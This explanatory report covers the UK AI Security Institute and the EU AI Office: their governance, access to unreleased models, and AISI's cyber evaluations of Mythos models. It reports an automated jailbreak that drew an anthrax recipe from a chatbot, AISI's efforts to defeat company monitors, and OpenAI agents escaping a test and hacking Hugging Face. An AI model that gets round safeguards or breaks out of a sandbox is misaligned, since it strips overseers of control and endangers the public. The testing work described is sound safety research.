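# How the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office shape AI governance across jurisdictions

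## What the two bodies are and how they began

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government that tests the most capable AI models and advises ministers on the risks it finds. The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that supervises the companies behind such models under the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). The two were set up within three months of each other, around the turn of 2024, and deal largely with the same few companies, most of them American. AISI works with developers by agreement and cannot compel or punish them, while the AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order changes and propose fines since 2 August 2026.

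### Models, evaluations and safeguards

An AI model is the trained program at the core of a product such as ChatGPT. People in the field call the most capable general models at any given time frontier models, but the label carries no legal weight in the EU. The AI Act instead uses the term general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, which The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* explains as a system that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into a wide range of tools and services. Some GPAI models count as having systemic risk because their capabilities or reach could lead to large-scale harm. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Act's duties for GPAI models fall on providers, the companies that develop the models and put them on the EU market.

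An evaluation is a structured test of a model. It may measure what the model can do (such as find a software flaw), what it tends to do when left to work alone, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse certain requests or filtering its answers.

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes a test of the last kind. Four AISI researchers asked a chatbot for the ingredients needed to make anthrax, and it refused. They then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The refusal was a safeguard, and the test measured how much effort it took to get past it. Finding out whether the recipe would have worked takes a different evaluation, one that tests the model's capabilities.

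### Why governments wanted their own tests

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, joined the UK government in June 2023 to lead its new work on AI safety. He recalled in the *Fourth progress report* (2024) of the AI Security Institute (AISI) that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had one AI researcher at the time. A government in that position has to rely on what developers tell it about their own products. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created AISI, objected to this reliance, telling The New York Times, "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework." AISI only partly solves the problem, because it gets access to models before release under voluntary agreements, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported, and a company can still refuse.

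Sunak's government also wanted to build the capacity to measure AI's risks before making policy, so that whatever policy followed would rest on evidence. Hogarth's report warned that premature or excessively broad regulation could damage innovation, and noted that the UK had not yet introduced new legislation. The EU, by contrast, already had a nearly finished law when it created the AI Office, and needed an organisation to administer it.

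### AISI: from taskforce to security institute

AISI began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general models on which others build products. It became AISI at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, according to the official biography of Nate Burnikell, who ran the taskforce's safety work and is now AISI's chief strategy officer. Sunak had called the summit, which was the first global one on AI safety. Its declaration on AI safety was backed by 28 countries, including the US and China, according to AISI's progress report. Eleven countries and the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, also agreed to work together on safety evaluations.

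By May 2024 the new institute had more than 30 technical researchers and had tested one frontier model before its release. It had also tested publicly available models, covering cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and the models' ability to act on their own. That month it made Inspect, its software for running evaluations, available for anyone to use. It was also running the secretariat of an international scientific report on AI risk, to which 30 countries contributed.

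On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). DSIT's announcement that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The department also introduced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. One of the team's first subjects was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. In a written statement to the UK Parliament, the government named fraud, cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons as the institute's other concerns, and said AISI would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

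How much changed in practice is open to dispute. Excluding bias did narrow AISI's scope on paper, because the government's launch announcement of November 2023 had promised to explore every risk from "social harms like bias and misinformation" up to loss of human control over AI. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle explained that AISI's staff are scientists and that deciding what counts as bias or discrimination is a job for politicians.

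Yet DSIT also quoted Kyle as saying that the institute's work would not change, and the record before 2025 mostly supports this. Bias was not among the four areas that AISI tested in April 2024. Its advisory board already included the head of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser. Some questions about AI's effect on society also remained after the change of name. The AI Security Institute's website still prominently features its experiments on how AI models persuade people. Loss of control remained a concern too, since Kyle named it in Munich among the things the scientists wanted to understand. The new name seems to have confirmed the institute's early direction, while ruling out two politically awkward subjects.

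### The AI Office: from Commission decision to regulator

The Commission created the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024 and placed it inside its directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology, the department that handles digital policy. The EU's legislators had agreed on the substance of the AI Act a month earlier but did not finish adopting it until that May, so the Act had staff to implement it before it became law. The Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, refers to the January decision in its definition of the AI Office.

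In May 2024 the Commission announced that the AI Office would have five units and more than 140 staff. One unit dealt with regulation and compliance and another with AI safety. The other three went beyond a regulator's usual work, covering research excellence in AI and robotics, innovation and policy coordination, and the use of AI for social benefit. Lucilla Sioli, a long-serving Commission official, became the office's first head.

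For two years the AI Office mostly helped to work out the details of the rules. It convened independent experts, who completed a voluntary Code of Practice that GPAI providers can use to show they comply with their duties. Those duties began to apply a few weeks later, on 2 August 2025. From 2 August 2026 the Commission could enforce them by investigating providers, ordering corrective measures and imposing fines, a change that *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes as a move from rulemaking to enforcement.

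The AI Office oversees more than frontier models. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it oversees the providers of GPAI models, and also AI systems (finished products, such as a chatbot) when the same company or group built both the system and the underlying model. It also oversees AI systems inside the very large online platforms and search engines that the EU regulates under its Digital Services Act. National authorities in the member states handle most other AI systems.

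The AI Office used the new powers within the month to send its first formal requests for information to GPAI providers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because it was a Monday, whereas 29 August was a Saturday.

### Which department holds AISI

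AISI's place in government changed in July 2026, and the published accounts conflict. When Andy Burnham became prime minister, he abolished DSIT, the department that had housed AISI since its founding. ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department* reported that DSIT's responsibilities would go to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which might suggest that AISI moved there too. AISI's own website still describes it as a directorate of DSIT, as did the footer of a page it published on 30 November 2026.

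The AI Security Institute (AISI) belongs to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the official account of the reorganisation, dated 22 July, lists AISI among the functions moving there, along with AI strategy and the adoption of AI in the public sector. The government's web page for AISI now places it in the Cabinet Office, and a Cabinet Office spokesperson answered reporters' questions about it in September, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. AISI's own website is out of date on this point. Part of the confusion may come from the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who holds his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the new business department, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*

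### Leadership, staff and money in late 2026

Hogarth remains AISI's chair. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, moved to a more senior role within DSIT, and Adam Beaumont, formerly head of AI at GCHQ, succeeded him as interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. In August 2026 Henry de Zoete, a government adviser who had helped set up AISI, became permanent director, and Burnikell became chief strategy officer, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). The AI Security Institute's June 2026 job advert, *Director AISI*, describes the director and the chief research officer as equal co-leaders, with the chief research officer in charge of science and the director in charge of policy, national security and operations. Jade Leung, who had helped build the institute's research as chief technology officer,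 left that post at the end of September and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

According to the same advert, AISI has about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical. The New York Times reported roughly 100 employees in May 2026, probably counting only technical staff.

Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million and reports a government grant of £240 million in 2025. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gets about $10 million a year. Besides running its own tests, AISI has awarded more than £27 million to over 60 outside teams for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

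On 24 October 2026 the government announced a further £120 million for the institute, which the finance minister, John Healey, confirmed in his Budget four days later. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) assigns the money to testing new AI systems and developing technical standards, but does not specify how many years it covers. At the rate Mint gives, £120 million would run AISI for a little under two years. If spread over five years, it would add about a third to the annual budget. The £500 million in the Budget cited in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* also covers AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

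The AI Office answers politically to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, security and democracy. Its lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, whose appointment the Commission announced just before enforcement began. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office's enforcement.

Two staff figures from the same week each cover only part of the AI Office. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. AP, in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), reported that the Commission was adding 38 people to the office to monitor companies. Even if all the newcomers joined the evaluation unit, it would still be smaller than AISI's technical staff. Budgets are harder to compare because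 the AI Office is part of a Commission department and draws on the Commission's budget, with no separate grant like AISI's.

### A research directorate and a regulator

AISI was not created by statute. It is a team of civil servants and scientists that the prime minister can reorganise by announcement, as Burnham did within days of taking office. Raconteur reported that Hogarth was among the critics, warning that civil servants leave when faced with random reorganisations. This informality can also help AISI. On 30 November 2026, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) set out the growing risks of AI in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which Burnham had asked them to publish, according to 10 Downing Street. He drew on their briefing when he called for international guardrails and announced a new cabinet committee on AI. AISI's influence depends on whether people in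 government and AI companies choose to listen.

The AI Office has a firmer legal basis than the UK Institute but less freedom, because the AI Act sets its tasks and changing them takes new legislation. It is not an independent agency. The Act gives the enforcement powers over GPAI models to the Commission, which entrusts the work to the AI Office. The Commission, which also negotiates trade with Washington and promotes European AI companies, therefore makes the final decision on any fine. Regulation is the AI Office's most important job, but it also keeps the research and policy tasks it received in 2024.

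### Key dates

- 1–2 November 2023: the UK hosts the Bletchley summit, and the Foundation Model Taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute.
- 24 January 2024: the European Commission decides to create the AI Office.
- 1 August 2024: the AI Act enters into force.
- 14 February 2025: the AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute.
- 2 August 2025: the AI Act's duties for GPAI providers begin to apply.
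- 22 July 2026: the British government announces AISI's move to the Cabinet Office.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission gains the power to enforce the duties of GPAI providers.
- 24 August 2026: the AI Office sends its first formal requests for information.

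## How the UK institute gets access to unreleased models

AISI cannot compel developers to share unreleased models, so its access depends on promises they made at two summits and on agreements it later reached with individual companies. The UK government says these arrangements gave AISI better access than any other state body outside the United States. They also left AISI vulnerable to losing access in 2026, when the US government began to restrict who could see new American models.

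### From summit promises to company agreements

The developers' agreement at Bletchley to cooperate on safety evaluations was political and not legally binding. By February 2024, AISI had begun testing models before their release, according to a progress report listed on its blog.

The companies made more detailed promises at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to assess the risks of its frontier models before releasing them and to publish the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

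The Seoul commitments are looser on outside testing. Companies should consider external evaluations "as appropriate", by independent evaluators, their home governments or other bodies those governments think suitable. So the commitments never guaranteed AISI access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Because these companies are American, the commitments also gave the US government some say over which foreign bodies should have access.

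AISI arranged its actual access to models separately. In April 2024 it signed an agreement with its American counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them. The two institutes published joint pre-release tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 in December. In September 2025 AISI described its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations". It expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 with a new research memorandum, and in May 2026 it announced a collaboration with Microsoft on dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

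AISI's access to other developers' models is less clear. In January 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access that Google DeepMind had given it to Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, declined to say, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Six months later he told MPs that AISI had evaluated all the recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He did not mention xAI or Meta.

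### What the developer hands over

A test starts when a developer gives AISI a version of an unreleased model. AISI evaluates it and tells the developer what it found, so the developer can fix weaknesses before launch. Narayan described this purpose in Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

AISI may receive a different version of a model from the one the public gets. In November 2025, for example, it reported on a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a copy saved at one point in the model's development. A company can keep changing a model and its safeguards after that point. Charlie Maynard, a member of the Business and Trade Committee, raised this problem with Narayan in July 2026, saying that AISI had been unable to verify how well the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked.

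AISI also needs models with some safeguards switched off, because it can learn little about how well a model could hack if the model refuses to help with hacking. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that AISI disabled the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that detect and block hacking requests, for tests in late July 2026.

Testers distinguish levels of access by how much of the model they can see. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, recommended in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that everyone adopt the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box. With black-box access, a tester can only send prompts and read the answers. With white-box access, a tester can examine the model's internal workings. Grey-box access falls between the two and can include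 reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. These traces can help a tester tell whether a model was unable to do a task or chose not to.

No law or common standard sets how much access AISI should get. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the think tank RUSI, describes access terms across the industry as fragmented and ad hoc, with no shared understanding of what counts as sufficient.

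Time also limits AISI's testing. Maynard said that AISI's work on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had produced only interim results because the testing window was compressed. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models and offered the committee more detail. He also said that AISI gets a first look "well before deployment". Both accounts can be true, because AISI can receive an early version in good time and still have too little time with the final one. AISI can work fast, and published findings on Anthropic's original Mythos model six days after the company announced it, The New York Times reported.

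Some of the results appear in the developer's system card, the safety document that a company publishes with a model, and others in AISI's own posts. In his January answer, Narayan committed only that AISI would aim to publish where commercial and security sensitivities allow, and he refused to give ongoing updates on which models it could access. If no results appear for a model, outsiders cannot tell whether AISI kept its results confidential or never received the model.

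### What developers gain

The main benefit to developers is that AISI finds flaws for them. In a March 2026 written answer on Parallel Parliament, Narayan said that AISI's testing had identified a large number of vulnerabilities in AI models. AISI's researchers have also tried to defeat the internal monitors that frontier companies use to watch their systems. The team doing this work has ties to the intelligence services and the National Cyber Security Centre, and British taxpayers pay for AISI's side of it.

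A public test can also help a company's reputation, because an outside assessment of a powerful model carries more weight than the developer's own. Security experts widely cited AISI's findings on Mythos, according to The New York Times. RUSI notes that in the United States, giving the government early access can also help a company win contracts. This incentive is presumably weaker in the UK, where the state is much smaller.

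Cooperation may also protect developers from regulation. In July, Narayan argued against a legal duty mainly on the grounds that the companies were already giving AISI what it needed.

### The American export controls of June 2026

At the start of June, the White House issued an executive order under which the US government would see certain powerful models before any other partner. RUSI explained that developers' participation was nominally voluntary and that a classified threshold determined which models the order covered.

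On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not separate foreign users from domestic ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. The University of Surrey says the controls ended on 1 July, but Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* describes them as only partially lifted.

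AISI had already seen both models by then. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI was among a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release. But the episode showed that Washington could cut off access to a model overnight, even for allies. In August the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access to the newest models, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of the newspaper's coverage.

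### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for selected American organisations only. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received it for testing. This was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

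Anthropic did not explain the decision, saying in its launch announcement only that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked the company to hold the model back, but Minval Politika's summary describes this as unconfirmed. In response to the story, the Cabinet Office noted that AISI had carried out pre-release testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before. Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, only the older Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

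Parliament was already pressing AISI to explain its work. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, complained in a letter of 7 September to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that his request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). Byrne did not mention Mythos 5.1, but de Zoete did in a letter to him that month, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the launch that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He also confirmed that AISI had tested Astra before its release.

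On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had reviewed them. Reuters, in a story carried by CNA, said Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. Stan (2026) writes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The administration official told Politico that the US wanted to secure its own systems first, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

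According to Politico, the White House asked the companies to wait, although some coverage called this a ban. A request to wait could explain how AISI had tested Astra earlier in the month, if American reviewers had finished with the model by then. But for AISI, a long enough wait has the same effect as a ban, because a company may release the model before AISI can test it. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna two days before Politico's story.

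The White House changed course two and a half weeks later. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* cites a Telegraph report that the change followed lobbying by Narayan. In a speech on 12 October, Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped ministers and technology executives reach the breakthrough, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

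Officials have put only part of this on the record. De Zoete confirmed that AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 at its launch, and Narayan confirmed the testing of Gemini 4 Argon. Reports of the White House request come from unnamed officials in both countries. As The Indian Express noted, ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. Narayan spoke of working with Washington to "retain" access rather than regain it.

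Gemini 4 Argon is also weak evidence that access returned to normal, because Politico's report named OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google. Narayan's speech did not establish that AISI had received Mythos 5.1 or the other models the two companies launched in September. When Bloomberg asked him how long the new understanding would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

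### The case for a legal right of access

Supporters of legislation can point out that the public learned of the Mythos 5.1 refusal from a newspaper, about a week after the launch. Because the government's policy is not to list the models AISI can test, an earlier refusal could have gone unnoticed. A law could require developers to notify AISI of every new frontier model and explain any delay in sharing it. AISI could then report refusals to Parliament.

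Supporters also argue that goodwill is a poor basis for national security. Narayan called AISI's access "very tenuous" in July, though he defended the system that produced it. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, was also concerned about the companies' own controls. In a letter of 4 September, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July.

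In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group that studies data and AI, called for a dedicated regulator that could compel developers to submit models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when it finds harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, the blogger oliritchie similarly notes that AISI could identify a serious risk and still have no power to act on it.

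*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that an arrangement is accountable only if overseers can observe a developer's conduct, demand a justification for it and impose consequences. AISI can observe developers' conduct with their consent, but it cannot impose consequences. Parliament could grant a right of access and the power to impose consequences separately. A right of access would make AISI's observation more secure, while the power to impose consequences would turn AISI, or whichever body received it, into a regulator.

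### The case against

Narayan told MPs in July that AISI owed its access to "capability, not statute". He said he knew of no country outside the United States that had obtained models before release through a legal requirement, and that AISI had obtained them from all three leading developers because it was good at testing. He did not rule out legislation, but wanted its supporters to show that it would produce a better result.

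The events of September weakened this argument. AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1, although Anthropic had given it earlier models and the institute was as capable after the launch as before. Technical skill gives a developer a reason to share a model, but it does not remove a third party's objection.

The argument about trust is more persuasive. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. A company that fears a penalty has good reason to involve its lawyers, share no more than the law requires and keep early versions to itself. AISI would lose something if a legal minimum replaced informal cooperation that now goes further, but it is hard to judge how much because the terms of that cooperation are largely private.

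Legislation could also be slow and rigid. As eWeek pointed out, drafters would have to decide whether the duty covered only the base model or also an agent built on it, with its own tools, passwords and internet connection. AISI and a developer can settle such questions for each model, while Parliament would have to write definitions that would still work several model generations later.

Finally, Britain has limited leverage over American companies. Narayan noted that none of the leading developers is incorporated in the UK or trains its models there, and that British law cannot control the increasingly capable Chinese models that anyone can download. However, Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there, so British courts could summon company representatives. But the companies' most valuable assets, including the models, are largely under American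 control.

### Could a British law have overcome the White House request?

A law against offering a frontier model in the UK before AISI had tested it would not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic offered that model only to American organisations, so there was no British launch for the law to block. Parliament could try to require access to every frontier model wherever it is sold, but it would then be asking a company to defy its own government over a product that nobody in Britain could buy.

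The law would have had more effect on models for general release, such as Claude Opus 5.5. A company can decline a White House request, which is not an order, and a legal duty in Britain would have given it a reason to. More probably, the company would have satisfied both governments by finishing the American review first and launching late in Britain, so AISI would have got its test but British users would have had to wait.

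A British law would probably fail against a binding American order. Anthropic complied with Lutnick's directive in June even though it had to withdraw two models from all its customers. If a British law had made the September request ineffective, the administration could have tried another directive. The legal basis for such orders is open to question. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), US senators asked the administration in August which powers it intended to use and how restrictions on foreign access were consistent with existing law. A developer that ignored an order while waiting for the answer would still be taking a large risk.

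Under a British statute, Parliament would therefore have learned more about refusals, but AISI would still have had no guarantee that it could test the models that matter most. Because the obstacle was another government, the University of Surrey's proposal to negotiate access guarantees between governments addresses the problem more directly. Those guarantees would need to be firmer than the April 2024 agreement between AISI and its American counterpart to share access to models, which did not prevent the dispute.

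### Where legislation stands

The government has not introduced a bill to give AISI statutory powers. The minister Feryal Clark did not offer any when she answered a parliamentary question about them in July 2025 (listed under "AI Security Institute"). She said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use.

Labour had promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. In January 2026, a speaker in the House of Lords complained that the government had stalled (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The promised AI bill did not advance after Andy Burnham became prime minister either, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

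In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, drawn from both houses of Parliament, called for an AI bill. It found that British oversight focuses on those who use AI systems and leaves regulators without adequate power to inspect models before release. The committee wants stricter duties for riskier systems and a single independent body with statutory enforcement powers, according to MyJoyOnline's *UK lawmakers demand new law to address AI threat to human rights*. In response, the government emphasised that Britain already has the best-resourced security institute in the world.

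The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is a narrower possibility. It would update the security duties of essential services and their digital suppliers. After Anthropic revealed what Mythos could do, an MP asked whether ministers would change the bill to deal with AI models that find software flaws, according to Westminster Brief. Stronger duties would help these organisations withstand AI-assisted attacks, but they would not give AISI access to unreleased models unless Parliament also added duties for AI developers.

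The most radical proposal is a private member's bill, which is introduced by an individual MP rather than the government. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, introduced it in September, and the campaign group ControlAI drafted the text. The bill would prohibit developing and using artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading the human authorities responsible. It would also have the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could contribute to such a system, as Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains. Applying the bill's definition of superintelligence would require measuring what unreleased models can do, which AISI can now attempt only with the developers' permission.

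Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Burnham to support the bill, but the government called it the wrong approach. The bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles, was due on 13 November 2026. Private members' bills rarely become law, and Mondaq thought this one unlikely to get much further without the government's support.

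## How the UK institute tests models and what it has found

Once a developer hands over a model, AISI has to turn a general worry, such as AI-assisted hacking, into a measurement that officials and companies will trust. Its method is easiest to follow for cyber attacks, because it has published more about them than about any other risk. A good example is its April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, the first model in Anthropic's Mythos line.

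### From a threat to a set of tasks

AISI cannot test every model on the market. In its first year it focused on models likely to match or beat the best general models of the day, because it expected to learn the most from them about where the technology was heading. As a state body, it can use national security information to decide which dangers to test for, which private testers usually cannot do.

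By November 2024 AISI had added tests of AI's effects on society to the four areas it had covered that spring. One of those four was agents, which are AI models that use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and work through many steps without a person directing each one. An early AISI plan also included tests of whether agents could copy themselves online or deceive people.

AISI bases its cyber attack tests on what a human attacker has to do. Some tests cover a single skill, such as working out how a program operates without seeing its source code. These are capture-the-flag challenges, a standard security training exercise in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters.

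The full suite has 96 of these tasks. AISI uses 70 of them for comparisons with older models, according to its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Of those 70, 18 suit people with a technical background but little security experience, and 25 suit apprentices with one to three years' experience. Another 19 are for practitioners with up to ten years' experience, and only eight are for experts with more than ten.

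A real attack chains dozens of such steps together, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attacker begins with a foothold inside and must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A second range, "Cooling Tower", focuses on operational technology, the systems that run industrial equipment.

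### Running and scoring the test

A model on its own only produces text. To let it act, AISI adds a scaffold, software that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results until the model finishes or uses up its budget of tokens, the fragments of words in which models read and write. If the budget is too small, a capable model stops before finishing and the test result understates its ability. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit.

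Testers call this effort to get a model's best performance elicitation. Switching off the developers' cyber classifiers serves the same purpose.

AISI runs its tests in Inspect, its free evaluation software, which testing bodies in other countries also use. An Inspect test combines a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to attempt them and a scorer that judges the result. AISI says the software can give a model tools, run conversations of several turns, and have a second model grade answers that have no single correct form. Agents work inside a sandbox, a virtual computer isolated from AISI's other systems.

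AISI repeats each task because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. In recent evaluations it made five attempts at each capture-the-flag challenge and usually ten at each range. It has since released optstop, a tool that saves computing power by stopping tests once the estimate is precise and continuing them where the results are still uncertain.

A cyber task is easier to score than an essay because the model either found the hidden string or did not. On a cyber range, AISI counts the steps completed. Staff then read the transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did, to check that it succeeded legitimately.

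The findings go to the government as well as the developer. AISI's estimates of how quickly models are improving help officials prepare, and the National Cyber Security Centre turns the findings into advice for businesses.

### What Mythos Preview could do

AISI began tracking cyber skills in 2023 by asking chatbots questions. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks two years before the Mythos test, and none could complete an expert-level task until April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks, using up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

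Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete all 32 steps of "The Last Ones", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never reached the end.

Mythos Preview failed to complete "Cooling Tower". It got stuck in the office computing part of the network before it reached any industrial equipment, so the result is little evidence of how well it could attack such equipment.

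AISI then tested a later snapshot of the same model and reported the results in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The later snapshot finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", a range no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI pointed out that ability can jump notably without a new model release.

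### What ten attempts can establish

Ten attempts can be enough to prove that a model can do something, but they are too few to estimate precisely how often it succeeds. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, the exact 95% confidence interval, meaning the range of underlying success rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 7% to 65%. Three or more successes would occur only about one time in 40 if the true rate were 7%, and three or fewer would be equally unusual if it were 65%.

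| Model and range | Finished | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, "The Last Ones" | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Mythos Preview (April), "The Last Ones" | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5, "The Last Ones" | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview (newer version), "The Last Ones" | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Mythos Preview (newer version), "Cooling Tower" | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

The two Mythos intervals overlap considerably. If nine successes had fallen at random among the twenty attempts on "The Last Ones", the newer version would have had six or more of them about 18% of the time. The doubling from three to six is therefore weak evidence of improvement by itself. The newer version also finished "Cooling Tower", which no earlier model had done, and this makes the case for improvement stronger.

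The number of steps completed is more informative than the number of finishes because it also shows how far the failed attempts got. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. That difference is better evidence that Mythos Preview surpassed Opus 4.6 than the fact that Mythos Preview finished three times and Opus 4.6 never did.

More attempts would narrow the intervals, but the simulated network would still differ from a real one. AISI's ranges have no active defenders or defensive software, and AISI does not penalise models for actions that would set off an alarm. The model also starts inside the network. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once given access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. The finding still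 matters to the many real organisations that are poorly defended.

### Time horizons

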